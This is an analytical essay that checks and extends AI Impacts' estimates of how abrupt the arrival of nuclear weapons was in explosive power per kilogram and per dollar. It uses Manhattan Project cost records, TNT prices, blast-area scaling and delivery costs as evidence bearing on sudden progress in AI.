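# Explosive power per dollar of nuclear and conventional weapons as evidence on abrupt technological progress

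## How does AI Impacts measure a jump, and how large was it per kilogram?

Nuclear weapons are a familiar example of abrupt technological progress. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best explosive was about 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a research project on how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and its consequences. The project's study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014, last updated December 2020), found a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

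AI Impacts studied the bomb as part of a wider search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. People who think about AI disagree over whether it will approach human ability gradually or in a leap, and a leap would probably leave less time to prepare. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore uses the frequency of past jumps as a baseline for the chance of one in AI, which evidence about AI itself can then raise or lower. Grace told Filan (2021) in *10*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a natural way to check a claim that AI will see a huge jump is to ask whether other things see huge jumps, and whether AI differs from them in some way that matters. The group looked for candidates by asking around online and offering bounties, which ran from $50 to $500 per example according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, rather than by sampling technologies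 at random.

### Turning a gain into years

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean progress far ahead of what one would expect from the past trend. It measures discontinuities in years, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019.

AI Impacts first chooses a measure, such as cotton ginned per worker per day or explosive power per kilogram. It then models the past trend, usually as either linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year), and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. It calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last points of whatever stretch of history seems relevant, rather than fitting a line to all the points. It then divides the new gain by that rate to get a number of years, and subtracts the years that actually passed since the previous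 data point.

In AI Impacts' example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new version reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time matters most when a field has stagnated. If nothing improves for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

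A jump counts as a "moderate" discontinuity at ten years of progress at once and a "large" one at a hundred, so the invented example falls just short of large. Many data points land ahead of a best-guess trend only because the data were thin or noisy and the guess was poor, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly broke from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. Grace admitted to Filan that years of progress "in one go" is a somewhat vague idea, since it is not obvious what counts as one go. This is hardly a problem for a single bomb.

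### The calculation for explosives

The TNT equivalent of an explosion is the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. By convention, one ton of TNT is 4.184 gigajoules, and a kiloton is a thousand tons. To compare explosives by weight, engineers use the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. TNT therefore has a factor of 1, and an explosive that does the same work with half the mass has a factor of 2.

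AI Impacts took its factors from a comparison table on Wikipedia and its dates from an online timeline of explosives. It based the pre-nuclear trend on two points. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5 and is dated to around the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest pre-nuclear explosive the group could find, has a factor of about 1.8 and is dated to 1942. The third point is Fat Man, the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945. It weighed about 4,670 kilograms and released as much energy as about 21 kilotons of TNT, or 4,500 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of bomb.

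With an exponential trend the sum is short:

- Growth rate of the old trend: ln(1.8 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 years = 0.00112 per year, or about 0.11% a year.
- Size of the new step: ln(4,500 ÷ 1.8) = 7.82.
- Years of past progress in that step: 7.82 ÷ 0.00112, or just under 7,000. Subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 makes no visible difference.

This agrees with the group's published figure of about 7,000 years, so these inputs are presumably close to the ones it used. Grace gave Davey an older figure of about 6,000 years in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (2017). She said that effectiveness had doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, then more than eleven times when they appeared. She called that estimate conservative, and it looks like the same calculation with some rounding, since at two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven more would take a little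 over 6,000 years.

The inputs to this calculation are somewhat questionable. An explosive has no single effectiveness factor, because the ranking depends on whether the test measures, for example, shattering steel or pushing air. Fat Man's score comes from its energy rather than from any such test. Hexanitrobenzene is also an odd choice for the best conventional explosive. Chemists in wartime Germany proposed a way to make it, but it is sensitive to light and has never been used in ordinary munitions. AI Impacts also calls Fat Man the first nuclear weapon, but the uranium bomb had fallen on Hiroshima three days earlier.

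| Change to the calculation | Jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|
| None | 7,000 |
| Gunpowder scores 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 7,500 |
| RDX, a high explosive in wide wartime use (1.6), replaces hexanitrobenzene | 7,800 |
| The Hiroshima bomb (about 3,400) replaces Fat Man | 6,700 |
| The trend starts with nitroglycerin (1.54, in 1847) and leaves out gunpowder | 4,800 |
| Linear trend through gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene | about 4 million |

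Errors in the estimate of the bomb's power barely change the result, because the calculation uses the logarithm of that power. The choice of past trend matters much more. AI Impacts reports that a linear trend, or an exponential one without the gunpowder point, still gives a jump of more than three thousand years. If the linear trend runs through the same two points, that figure is a considerable understatement, because explosives had gained 1.3 units in eleven centuries and Fat Man added about 4,500.

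Having only two data points over eleven centuries does little to weaken the finding of a large discontinuity. AI Impacts left out many explosives from between 800 and 1942, but by its account early explosives all score between about 1 and 3, so including them could not make the earlier trend steep. Fat Man would fall short of a large discontinuity only if the strength of explosives had been doubling about every nine years before 1945, and the actual doubling time was about six hundred years.

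That slow trend is also a reason to be careful with the figure of seven thousand years. When a trend is nearly flat, even a small improvement equals many years of progress. At 0.11% a year, a new chemical explosive only 12% stronger than hexanitrobenzene would have counted as a hundred-year jump, though presumably nobody would have judged it robust. The figure therefore reflects the slow progress in chemical explosives since gunpowder as well as the size of the gain in 1945. The 2,500-fold gain over the best chemical explosive doesn't depend on the earlier trend, and it is still enormous.

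There is also a bias in the other direction, because the bomb's score uses its whole mass, including the casing and fuzes, while the chemical scores are for bare explosive. AI Impacts says this modestly understates the jump, and "modestly" seems right. Grand Slam, the largest British bomb of the war, weighed nearly ten tonnes and released the equivalent of about 6.5 tons of TNT, which is a score of 0.66. Measuring Fat Man's jump from Grand Slam's score adds roughly nine hundred years. Counting only the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in Fat Man would raise the answer to almost 13,000 years, but plutonium on its own is not a weapon.

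### Why the step was so large

AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between the energies of chemical and nuclear reactions. People who cite nuclear weapons as a case of abrupt progress sometimes have in mind a different cause, the critical mass of material needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. But chemical explosives work by chain reactions too, as Grace pointed out, so the chain reaction cannot be what separates the two kinds of bomb.

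*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials. Gunpowder holds 3 megajoules, TNT holds 4.6, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The next entry up is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen whose decay releases about 584,000 megajoules per kilogram. Uranium in a breeder reactor yields about 80 million. No amount of improvement in chemical explosives could have closed the gap between hydrogen and tritium.

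But Grace recognized that a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a jump. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to take the land speed lead were only a little faster than earlier cars. Jet cars then improved faster than piston cars had. Why didn't nuclear weapons also start out barely better than TNT and improve each year?

Her answer in that February 2015 post relied on critical mass. To make a nuclear weapon weaker for its weight, a designer would have to use less fissile material, make the device smaller, or contain it less well. Each of these lets more neutrons escape without hitting a nucleus, and below the critical point there is no nuclear explosion. She argued that even if people had known about fission for centuries and put a little effort into it every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, at some point,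 powerful ones.

Seven weeks earlier, Grace had argued that the critical mass explained almost none of the jump. She wrote that nobody knew concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission in 1938, and the first detonation came less than seven years later. Even if nuclear weapons had started out feeble and strengthened smoothly over that whole period, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress every year. On this view, the threshold only made the progress sudden instead of spread over a few years, and the energy gap between nuclear and conventional explosives accounted for the rest of the jump.

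The two posts can both be right because they are about different histories. Nuclear weapons were actually developed so quickly that smoothing out the progress changes little. In the February post's slower, hypothetical history, the need for a critical mass would have prevented weak bombs from appearing over the intervening centuries.

Even there, the argument is weaker than it looks. A reader objected under Grace's February post that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily small. A bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium may "fizzle", blowing itself apart before releasing most of its energy and yielding less than a kiloton. The American Davy Crockett warhead yielded about 10 tons of TNT, well within the range of large conventional explosions. Another commenter replied that Grace probably meant explosive power for a given mass, and on that measure the Davy Crockett is much more like other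 nuclear weapons.

The arithmetic supports the reply. The Davy Crockett warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so a yield of 10 tons gives it a score of more than 400. If it had been the first nuclear weapon, the jump would have been about 4,900 years. A bomb of Fat Man's weight that fizzled at half a kiloton would have scored about 107, for a jump of about 3,600 years. To keep the jump under a hundred years, Fat Man would have had to release less than ten tons of TNT, under a two-thousandth of its actual yield. Weak nuclear weapons were physically possible, but a device had to fail almost completely before it was weak by the standards of chemical explosives. The energy gap can therefore account for a very large jump even if the critical mass contributed little.

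Fat Man was a crude bomb. Plutonium made up little more than a thousandth of the bomb's weight and released less than a fifth of the energy it held. Designers had improved on it another thousandfold by 1960. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that even a crude nuclear bomb could far outperform conventional explosives.

The commenter who defended Grace added that yield is only part of the matter, and that the important question is how the difficulty of building a weapon changes with its size. If a weak bomb costs as much as a strong one, nobody will build the weak one, even if physics allows it. Similarly, AI Impacts expects that storing energy in nuclear fuel instead of chemical fuel could some day bring another dramatic jump in energy per kilogram, "though arguably not in the cost-effectiveness".

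## What did a ton of explosive power cost from a nuclear weapon and from TNT?

Explosive power per dollar is harder to work out than explosive power per kilogram, partly because the cost of a nuclear weapon can be measured in two ways. The marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost is everything spent on the programme so far, including research and factories, divided by the number of bombs made. By August 1945, the United States had spent nearly $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, and had made four bombs, at an average cost of almost $500 million each. Estimates of the marginal cost ranged from $1 million to $25 million.

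AI Impacts calculated both costs for the nine bombs the United States had made by the summer of 1946, assuming each yielded 20 kilotons, and compared them with the costs of two chemical explosives. All figures are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Basis of the figure | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Multiple of the TNT cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 10 cents a pound, adjusted for having 0.42 of TNT's power | $5,600 | 0.5 |
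| TNT | 44 cents a pound | $10,500 | 1 |
| Early nuclear bomb, marginal | $335 million ÷ 20 kilotons | $16,800 | 1.6 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average | $20 billion ÷ 180 kilotons | $111,000 | 11 |
| Planned modern arsenal | $60 billion ÷ 3,000 weapons of 50 kilotons | $400 | 0.04 |

On these figures, an early bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as the same energy in TNT even excluding the cost of the factories, and more than ten times as much including it. Per kilogram, the same bomb had about 2,500 times the explosive power of the best chemical explosive.

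The last row, included only for comparison, comes from a 2013 American plan. Some of the 3,000 weapons were probably refurbished rather than new. AI Impacts treated them all as a 50-kiloton design, which was meant to replace a bomb of up to 360 kilotons, so its makers were not trying to maximize energy per dollar.

AI Impacts had chemical explosive prices from only one date, so it had no past trend to compare with and did not convert these figures into years of progress. It found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, but the evidence is weak, and better prices could reveal a large jump.

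### The price of TNT

The TNT price is probably misdated. AI Impacts treats it as a 1920 price when converting it to 2014 dollars, but its own note cites congressional hearings on a bill for 1918, in a session that ran from December 1917 to November 1918. American consumer prices rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920, so 44 cents in 1918 was worth more than AI Impacts assumed. If the price is from 1918, TNT cost about $13,800 a ton in 2014 dollars, and the early bomb's marginal cost falls from 1.6 times that of TNT to 1.2 times.

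An earlier version of the comparison seems to have dated the TNT price correctly. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compared the $25 million cost of "an early 200kt nuclear weapon" with $21 million for the equivalent TNT. The 200 must be a mistake for 20, since no bomb of the 1940s came near 200 kilotons, and $21 million for 200 kilotons of TNT would be only 5 cents a pound. For 20 kilotons, the price is 52 cents a pound, which is almost exactly 44 cents in 1918 adjusted to 1945 dollars.

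The more serious problem is that a First World War price is weak evidence of what TNT cost in 1945. AI Impacts gives no price from the Second World War. WMAL's *War in Ukraine Causing Global Shortage of TNT* (2025) reports that TNT once cost about 50 cents a pound but gives no date, and 50 cents was worth more than four times as much in 1945 as in 1980. Governments were buying explosives in a hurry in 1918, and chemical plants had nearly three decades to improve by 1945, so the price could well have been much lower by then.

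Without a TNT price, we can still calculate the price at which TNT would have matched the bomb. Twenty kilotons is equivalent to 40 million pounds of TNT, so a $25 million bomb matches TNT at 62.5 cents a pound in 1945 money, and a $1 million bomb matches it at 2.5 cents. If TNT cost 10 cents a pound, the $25 million bomb was about six times as expensive as the equivalent TNT, and the $1 million bomb was a quarter of the price. Whether the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than TNT depends partly on the TNT price, but more on which of the two bomb costs is right.

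The ammonium nitrate row has a smaller problem of the same kind. The hearings gave a range of 10 to 15.5 cents a pound, and AI Impacts used the low end. The high end would give about $8,700 a ton instead of $5,600. Ammonium nitrate matters because wartime bombs often held amatol, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and TNT that would have been cheaper than pure TNT.

Both chemical figures also leave out the casing, the fuze and the work of filling the bomb. The figures for nuclear bombs include more, so the comparison favours conventional explosives. AI Impacts says this may very substantially understate the price of conventional explosives. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a summary of figures from the 1998 study *Atomic Audit*, allows a rough upper limit. It puts American spending on bombs, mines and grenades from 1942 to 1945 at $31.5 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $2.8 billion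 at the time. American aircraft dropped around two million tons of bombs, perhaps half of it explosive. If the money had bought only these bombs, they would have cost about $1.40 per pound of explosive. The true figure must be lower, because the money also paid for mines, grenades and bombs that nobody dropped. But if it was above 62.5 cents, even a $25 million nuclear bomb would have been cheaper for the same explosive power.

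### The cost of the factories

The average cost in the table is too low, for two reasons. First, AI Impacts treated the $20 billion it took from Brookings as 2014 dollars, but Brookings gives it in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes a figure of $26 billion that is in 2014 dollars, which would raise the average from $111,000 a ton to $144,000. Second, the $20 billion covers spending up to August 1945, while the nine bombs include those made up to the summer of 1946. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) in November that the total had reached perhaps $2.1 billion. Using that sum raises the average to about $156,000 a ton and still leaves out eight months of spending.

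The average cost per ton of explosive power from the first nine bombs was roughly eleven to fifteen times that of TNT, depending on the date assigned to the TNT price. But an average taken so early reflects the small number of bombs more than the weapon itself. In August 1945, when there were four bombs, the average was more than twice as high.

Most of the money had gone into buildings and equipment that would make many more bombs. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) splits the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 into $1.38 billion for plant (73%) and $508 million for operations. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of all spending, Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, for 21%, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, for 4%. The split between plant and operations is somewhat uncertain because the underlying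 history does not define the terms, and Wellerstein had to guess that "plant" means start-up and one-off costs.

If 20 kilotons of TNT cost $21 million and each further bomb cost $1 million, the average cost of a bomb, including the original $1.9 billion, would have fallen to the cost of the equivalent TNT after about 95 bombs. At $5 million per further bomb, it would have taken about 120. At $25 million, the average would never have fallen that far, because each new bomb would have cost more than the TNT it replaced. The American stockpile passed a hundred weapons in 1949, but by then the government had also paid for more production facilities, so the break-even point would have come somewhat later.

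### The cost of one more bomb

The $25 million figure comes from Charles Sweeney, the pilot who flew the bomb to Nagasaki. Just before the flight, Admiral Purnell asked him whether he knew how much the bomb cost. Sweeney answered that it was about $25 million, and Purnell told him to make sure they got their money's worth. Sweeney is unlikely to have seen the project's accounts, which may not have contained the answer anyway. When a reader asked Wellerstein about the marginal cost of the early bombs, he replied that nobody had really kept track of it and that it is very hard to work out from the surviving financial records.

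J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave a figure 25 times lower. By 1946 he had estimated that a bomb's cost should easily fall to about $1 million with the existing plants and production methods. For a 20-kiloton bomb, that is $50 a ton, or about $670 in 2014 dollars, roughly a sixteenth of the TNT figure in AI Impacts' table.

Oppenheimer had already said something similar to the Senate committee in December 1945, in testimony that Ptak (2019) reprints. He started from a figure of $10 for delivering a pound of conventional explosive to the enemy, and said that atomic bombs were more than a hundred times cheaper for the same tonnage. At $10 a pound, 20 kilotons would cost $400 million, so his claim implies less than $4 million for a nuclear bomb and its delivery together. He cautioned that he did not know how reliable the $10 figure was, and that he could not give an accurate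 cost for the bomb, partly because he didn't know it and partly because it was secret. Both estimates are Oppenheimer's, so the testimony is not independent support for the $1 million figure.

Running costs and output give a better check. After the war, official estimates put the running costs of Hanford at $3.5 million a month. The two uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost $6 million (gaseous diffusion) and $12 million (electromagnetic) a month, bringing the total to $21.5 million. Groves expected three bombs in August, five in November and seven in December, according to a memorandum quoted in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. Dividing the monthly running costs by the expected output gives about $7 million a bomb in August, falling to about $3 million by December.

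But the plants produced bombs much more slowly than that. There were four by August 1945 and nine by the end of the following July, so the country made five bombs in eleven months. Dividing all the running costs of Oak Ridge and Hanford among those five gives about $47 million each, nearly twice Sweeney's figure. This overstates their cost, because they were plutonium bombs and Oak Ridge was mostly adding to a stock of uranium for later use. Hanford's running costs alone come to about $8 million a bomb. Adding Los Alamos's running costs, at the June 1945 rate, raises this to $11 million, although much of the laboratory's work was research on future weapons.

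| Estimate, for a 20-kiloton bomb | Cost per bomb, in dollars of the time | Cost per ton, in 2014 dollars | TNT price that would match it, cents per pound in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney's remark | $25 million | $16,800 | 62.5 |
| Hanford's running costs, bombs actually made | $8 million | $5,200 | 19 |
| All three plants' running costs, Groves's planned output | $3–7 million | $2,100–4,800 | 8–18 |
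| Oppenheimer to the Senate | under $4 million | under $2,700 | under 10 |
| Oppenheimer's expected cost | $1 million | $670 | 2.5 |

Neither original estimate fits the cost of a bomb in 1945 very well. If the plants had worked as Groves planned, a bomb would have cost $3–7 million, about halfway between the two estimates in proportional terms. Sweeney's figure looks too high for a plutonium bomb unless it includes the cost of uranium the bomb did not use. Oppenheimer's looks too low for the first year, but he was describing what the cost should fall to, and he may well have been right.

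This casts some doubt on AI Impacts' conclusion. If a bomb cost $3–7 million, a ton of its explosive power cost between a fifth and a half of the $10,500 that the group's table gives for TNT. If TNT instead cost 10 cents a pound in 1945, a ton of explosive power cost about the same from early bombs as from TNT. In both cases, the gain in explosive power per dollar was nowhere near the gain per kilogram.

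A much smaller gain could still be a discontinuity. If the cost had dropped to $1 million at once, the sixteenfold improvement would count as a large discontinuity as long as the price of explosive power had previously been falling by less than about 2.7% a year. Nobody has the price series needed to check this. Explosive power per kilogram had grown far more slowly than 2.7% a year, but prices can fall for other reasons, such as cheaper raw materials or larger factories.

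### How quickly the cost fell

During the war the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, postponed any savings that might cause even a brief delay, according to its official history. This left plenty of waste to cut afterwards. Groves told the Senate committee that he was closing the least useful sections at Oak Ridge, and that cutting spending by 35% might reduce production by only 10%. That alone would lower the cost of each unit by more than a quarter. He expected total running costs to fall to 50–60% of their 1945 level within two years.

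The official estimate just after the war put the electromagnetic plant's running costs at $12 million a month. By late 1946, with part of the plant on standby, they were down to about $3.3 million. Engineers at the gaseous diffusion plant then found that they could enrich uranium to about 94% without the electromagnetic plant, which had until then done the last stage of enrichment. In December Groves approved closing most of the electromagnetic plant, which was expected to save more than $2 million a month. Output of uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, stayed at about 2.5 kilograms a day.

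The Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or about twenty days of that output. Twenty days of production cost $12 million at the running costs estimated just after the war, about $6 million by the autumn of 1946, and about $4.5 million after the December closures. These figures assume that the diffusion plant kept costing $6 million a month. The earliest figure is too low, because Oak Ridge was producing less uranium then. The figures suggest that the cost of the material fell by more than half in about a year.

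Better designs then got more energy out of each kilogram of fissile material. Norris, Cochran and Arkin write that a change called levitation raised the yield by 75% for the same amount of material. The United States tested it in the spring of 1948 and used it in the Mark 4, the first mass-produced nuclear bomb, which it built from March 1949 to April 1951. If nothing else had changed, the material for a ton of explosive power would have cost 43% less. Together with the savings at Oak Ridge, this makes Oppenheimer's $1 million plausible by about 1950, although it does not prove that anyone achieved it.

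By 1951 some politicians expected much lower costs. Senator Brien McMahon, chair of the congressional committee on atomic energy, predicted that within three years the country could mass-produce bombs for less than the price of a heavy tank each, about $200,000, according to Time's *Cut-Rate Defense*. At 20 kilotons a bomb, that is about $90 a ton in 2014 dollars, less than a hundredth of the TNT figure. McMahon also claimed that firepower from atomic bombs was "hundreds of times cheaper, dollar for dollar" than conventional explosives, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

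McMahon's numbers deserve some suspicion because he was campaigning for a much larger stockpile. By NTI's account, he did not let officials brief him on the size of the existing one until September 1951, the day after he had called on the Senate to go all-out in producing more. Brookings' *Atomic Audit* found that the popular belief that nuclear weapons gave "a bigger bang for a buck" was never validated. AI Impacts takes this disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were not radically cheaper or more expensive than other weapons, but a claim that nobody checked could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. At $400 a ton, the weapons in the 2013 plan would give far more energy per dollar than TNT did, but they would cost more than four times as much per ton as McMahon had promised for 1954.

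## Is explosive power per dollar the right measure?

Armies in the Second World War wanted to destroy cities and factories, and explosive power per dollar is only a rough measure of how well a weapon does that. It overstates the value of nuclear weapons in one way, because one very large explosion destroys less than many small ones with the same total energy. But it also understates their value, because carrying all those small bombs to a target takes many aircraft.

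### The area that one bomb destroys

The distance at which a blast can knock down a given building grows with roughly the cube root of the energy released. The area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. A 20-kiloton bomb has the energy of 20,000 one-ton charges of TNT, but about 740 of those charges (20,000 to the power of two-thirds) would flatten as much ground if their blasts didn't overlap. Most of the nuclear bomb's extra energy goes into hitting the centre much harder than is needed to knock down the buildings there.

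By this measure an early nuclear bomb looks expensive. At 52 cents a pound, the 1945 price implied by Grace's comparison, 20 kilotons of TNT cost $21 million, but the 740 tons needed to destroy the same area as the bomb cost only about $770,000. A $25 million bomb cost more than thirty times as much as that, and even a $1 million bomb cost slightly more.

The figure of 740 is rough. Aircraft cannot space bombs perfectly, and 740 one-ton charges scattered at random would miss more than a third of the area. Hitting 90% of it would take about 2.3 times as many. But most wartime bombs were much smaller than one ton, and small charges destroy more area per ton. About 370 tons of TNT, split into charges of an eighth of a ton, would match the nuclear bomb, so the two adjustments roughly cancel. The two-thirds rule also covers only blast, and fire did much of the damage in both nuclear and conventional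 attacks on Japanese cities.

Some of a bomb's explosive power is also wasted when the city is smaller than the area the bomb can destroy. As the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), one well-aimed bomb destroys a city of 100,000 people about as effectively as a city of 25,000. Oppenheimer thought the Nagasaki bomb could have destroyed ten square miles if there had been that much city to destroy.

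### The cost of delivery

Grace noted in her 2015 post on cost-effectiveness that the cost of using nuclear weapons might have changed more abruptly than the cost of making them. One plane can carry a nuclear bomb, whereas "a rain of small bombs requires many", and she thought the planes and crews cost much more than the bombs. She generally expects progress to be smoother on measures closer to what people care about, but suspected that nuclear weapons might be an exception. She thought destruction per dollar would be a better measure than energy per dollar, and the effect on the chance of winning the war better still. AI Impacts did not pursue either, since even the energy figures had been hard to find.

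The $10 a pound that Oppenheimer gave the Senate committee for conventional explosive included delivery. He believed the figure came from Army Ordnance. In the testimony that Ptak reprints, he took 10,000 tons of conventional explosive as the effective equivalent of one atomic bomb. That is 20 million pounds, which would cost $200 million including delivery. He said an atomic bomb and the equipment for delivering it would cost far less.

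Senator Thomas Hart objected that ordinary bombs spread their destruction over a wider area. Oppenheimer replied that he had counted the atomic bomb as 10,000 tons, less than its actual energy, partly to allow for this. He said atomic bombs were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and between 10 and 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed. He added that nobody would use one on a target as small as three houses.

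His allowance for area was probably much too small. He cut the tonnage by about half, while the two-thirds rule cuts it by a factor of 27, to 740 tons. Delivering that much at $10 a pound would cost about $15 million instead of $200 million. A nuclear bomb would be at least ten times cheaper than that only if it cost no more than $1.5 million including delivery, which is close to what Oppenheimer hoped a bomb would eventually cost.

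Brodie's count of aircraft supports the lower tonnage. In the chapter before *Implications for Military Policy*, he wrote that a conventional attack would need at least 500 bomber sorties to do what one plane did at Hiroshima. If about half of a bomb's weight is explosive, 740 tons of explosive means about 1,500 tons of bombs, or three tons per aircraft, which is a plausible load. B-29s carried two tons each on their first raid against Japan, when most of the weight was fuel, and considerably more once they had closer bases. To deliver 10,000 tons of explosive, each of the 500 aircraft would have had to carry forty tons, far more than any bomber of the time could.

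The figure of $10 a pound is harder to check. If American aircraft dropped about a million tons of explosive during the war, it implies that bombing cost around $20 billion in total. Brodie's figures put the cost of the whole war at $200–300 billion, so bombing would have been 7–10% of that. This share seems reasonable, but so would the shares implied by $5 or $20 a pound.

The table compares several estimates of a nuclear bomb's cost with the cost of conventional alternatives. A figure above 1 means the nuclear bomb was more expensive.

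| Cost of a 20-kiloton bomb | Relative to TNT with the same energy ($21 million) | Relative to TNT covering the same area ($770,000) | Relative to delivered bombs covering the same area ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1.2 | 32 | 1.7 |
| $7 million | 0.3 | 9 | 0.5 |
| $3 million | 0.14 | 4 | 0.2 |
| $1 million | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.07 |

The corrections for area and delivery nearly cancel. Allowing for area makes TNT 27 times more competitive, and allowing for delivery makes it about 19 times less competitive, since $10 is about 19 times 52 cents. The last column leaves out the cost of delivering the nuclear bomb, but at the same rate, delivery would add only about $50,000 for a bomb of Fat Man's weight. Explosive power per dollar therefore gives roughly the right answer for 1945, though largely by luck. If TNT cost only 10 cents a pound, the comparison by energy would be about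 five times less favourable to the nuclear bomb, but the last column would hardly change, because explosive was a small part of the cost of bombing.

### Scarce bombs and lost aircraft

General H. H. Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected that delivering an atomic bomb would take far more than one plane. He wrote in a November 1945 report that the very heavy bomber was the only effective way to deliver atomic bombs, and that it was certain to succeed only with air superiority. The bomb's "great unit cost" also meant that nearly every one had to reach its target. An air force might therefore have to mount a large operation to deliver just one or two bombs.

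Brodie accepted this for 1945 but thought it would soon stop being true. If the United States had spent $2 billion to make twenty bombs, each had cost $100 million, about as much as a battleship. But at Oppenheimer's figure of $1 million, a bomb would cost substantially less than two fully equipped B-17 bombers, and the United States had lost many B-17s in the war. An attacker with 5,000 bombs who needed 500 hits could lose nine bombs for every one that arrived. The bombs would cost $5 billion, and Brodie thought a billion dollars' worth of damage per hit was a conservative estimate. He concluded that the bomb made destroying cities immeasurably cheaper, in both the air forces and the missiles required.

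At that rate of loss the bomb isn't especially cheap. Ten bombs would cost $10 million and ten B-17s more than $5 million, so destroying each city would cost at least $15 million, about as much as the equivalent conventional bombing at Oppenheimer's $10 a pound. But no air force could have kept up conventional bombing with such losses. Brodie put the tolerable loss rate at roughly one aircraft in ten, because the same planes had to fly again and again. The nuclear bomb's advantage was that an attack could succeed even if most of the aircraft never came back.

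A willingness to lose aircraft also increased their range. Bombers on ordinary raids had to carry fuel for the return trip and enough bombs to make the flight worthwhile. Brodie estimated that a plane able to fly 6,000 miles could bomb only targets less than 1,500 miles away on such raids. With one atomic bomb and no need to return, it could use almost its full range, which no quantity of cheap TNT would have allowed existing aircraft to do.

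Brodie was describing a large stockpile, though, and Arnold the existing one. The United States had nine bombs in the summer of 1946. Brodie himself argued that the number of bombs available would matter more than their price in determining how many an attacker could accept losing. An attacker that lost nine bombs for each hit would use up a stockpile of nine, whatever each bomb cost.

### Deaths per dollar and time per target

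In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) roughly compared nuclear weapons with firebombing by deaths instead of area. He took a figure of £5,000 per death for firebombing from a thesis, tentatively converted it to $10,000, and assumed that each nuclear weapon would kill about 100,000 people. On these assumptions, the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing even with the full cost of the Manhattan Project included, since four bombs for $2 billion works out at $5,000 per death. He estimated that by 1950, when there were more than a hundred nuclear weapons, they were about ten times cheaper per death than firebombing.

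The wartime estimate is roughly consistent with what happened. Estimates of the total deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki range from about 110,000 to 210,000, so dividing the whole $2 billion among them gives between $9,500 and $18,000 per death. A pound was worth about $4 during the war, which would put the firebombing figure nearer $20,000. The 1950 estimate looks cautious given Christiano's inputs. A hundred bombs at $25 million each, plus $2 billion for development, come to $45 million a bomb, or $450 per death.

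The firebombing figure is the weakest part of the comparison. It is in pounds sterling, so it presumably describes the British campaign against Germany, and attacks on Japanese cities could be far deadlier for their size. The raid on Tokyo in March 1945 dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries and killed perhaps 100,000 people. At Oppenheimer's $10 a pound, that is about $340 per death, less than the nuclear figure for 1950. This was the deadliest raid of the war and a poor guide to the average, but it shows that the size of the improvement depends heavily on which raids one compares.

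If Christiano's tenfold estimate is right, the improvement was probably a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms. He notes that the wider economy took about twenty years to double. If the cost per death had been halving at that pace, a tenfold fall would have taken 66 years instead of about five. The jump would then equal roughly sixty years of earlier progress, much less than the seven thousand years for explosive power per kilogram. But nobody has shown that the earlier trend was that slow, and bombers had improved quickly before 1945.

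A commenter on Christiano's post thought any measure in dollars and tons would be misleading, because it makes a bombing campaign and a single flight look interchangeable. They proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. Brodie made a similar point in 1946. He wrote that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city as effectively as the atomic bomb, and that the essential change the bomb brought was to "concentrate the violence in terms of time."

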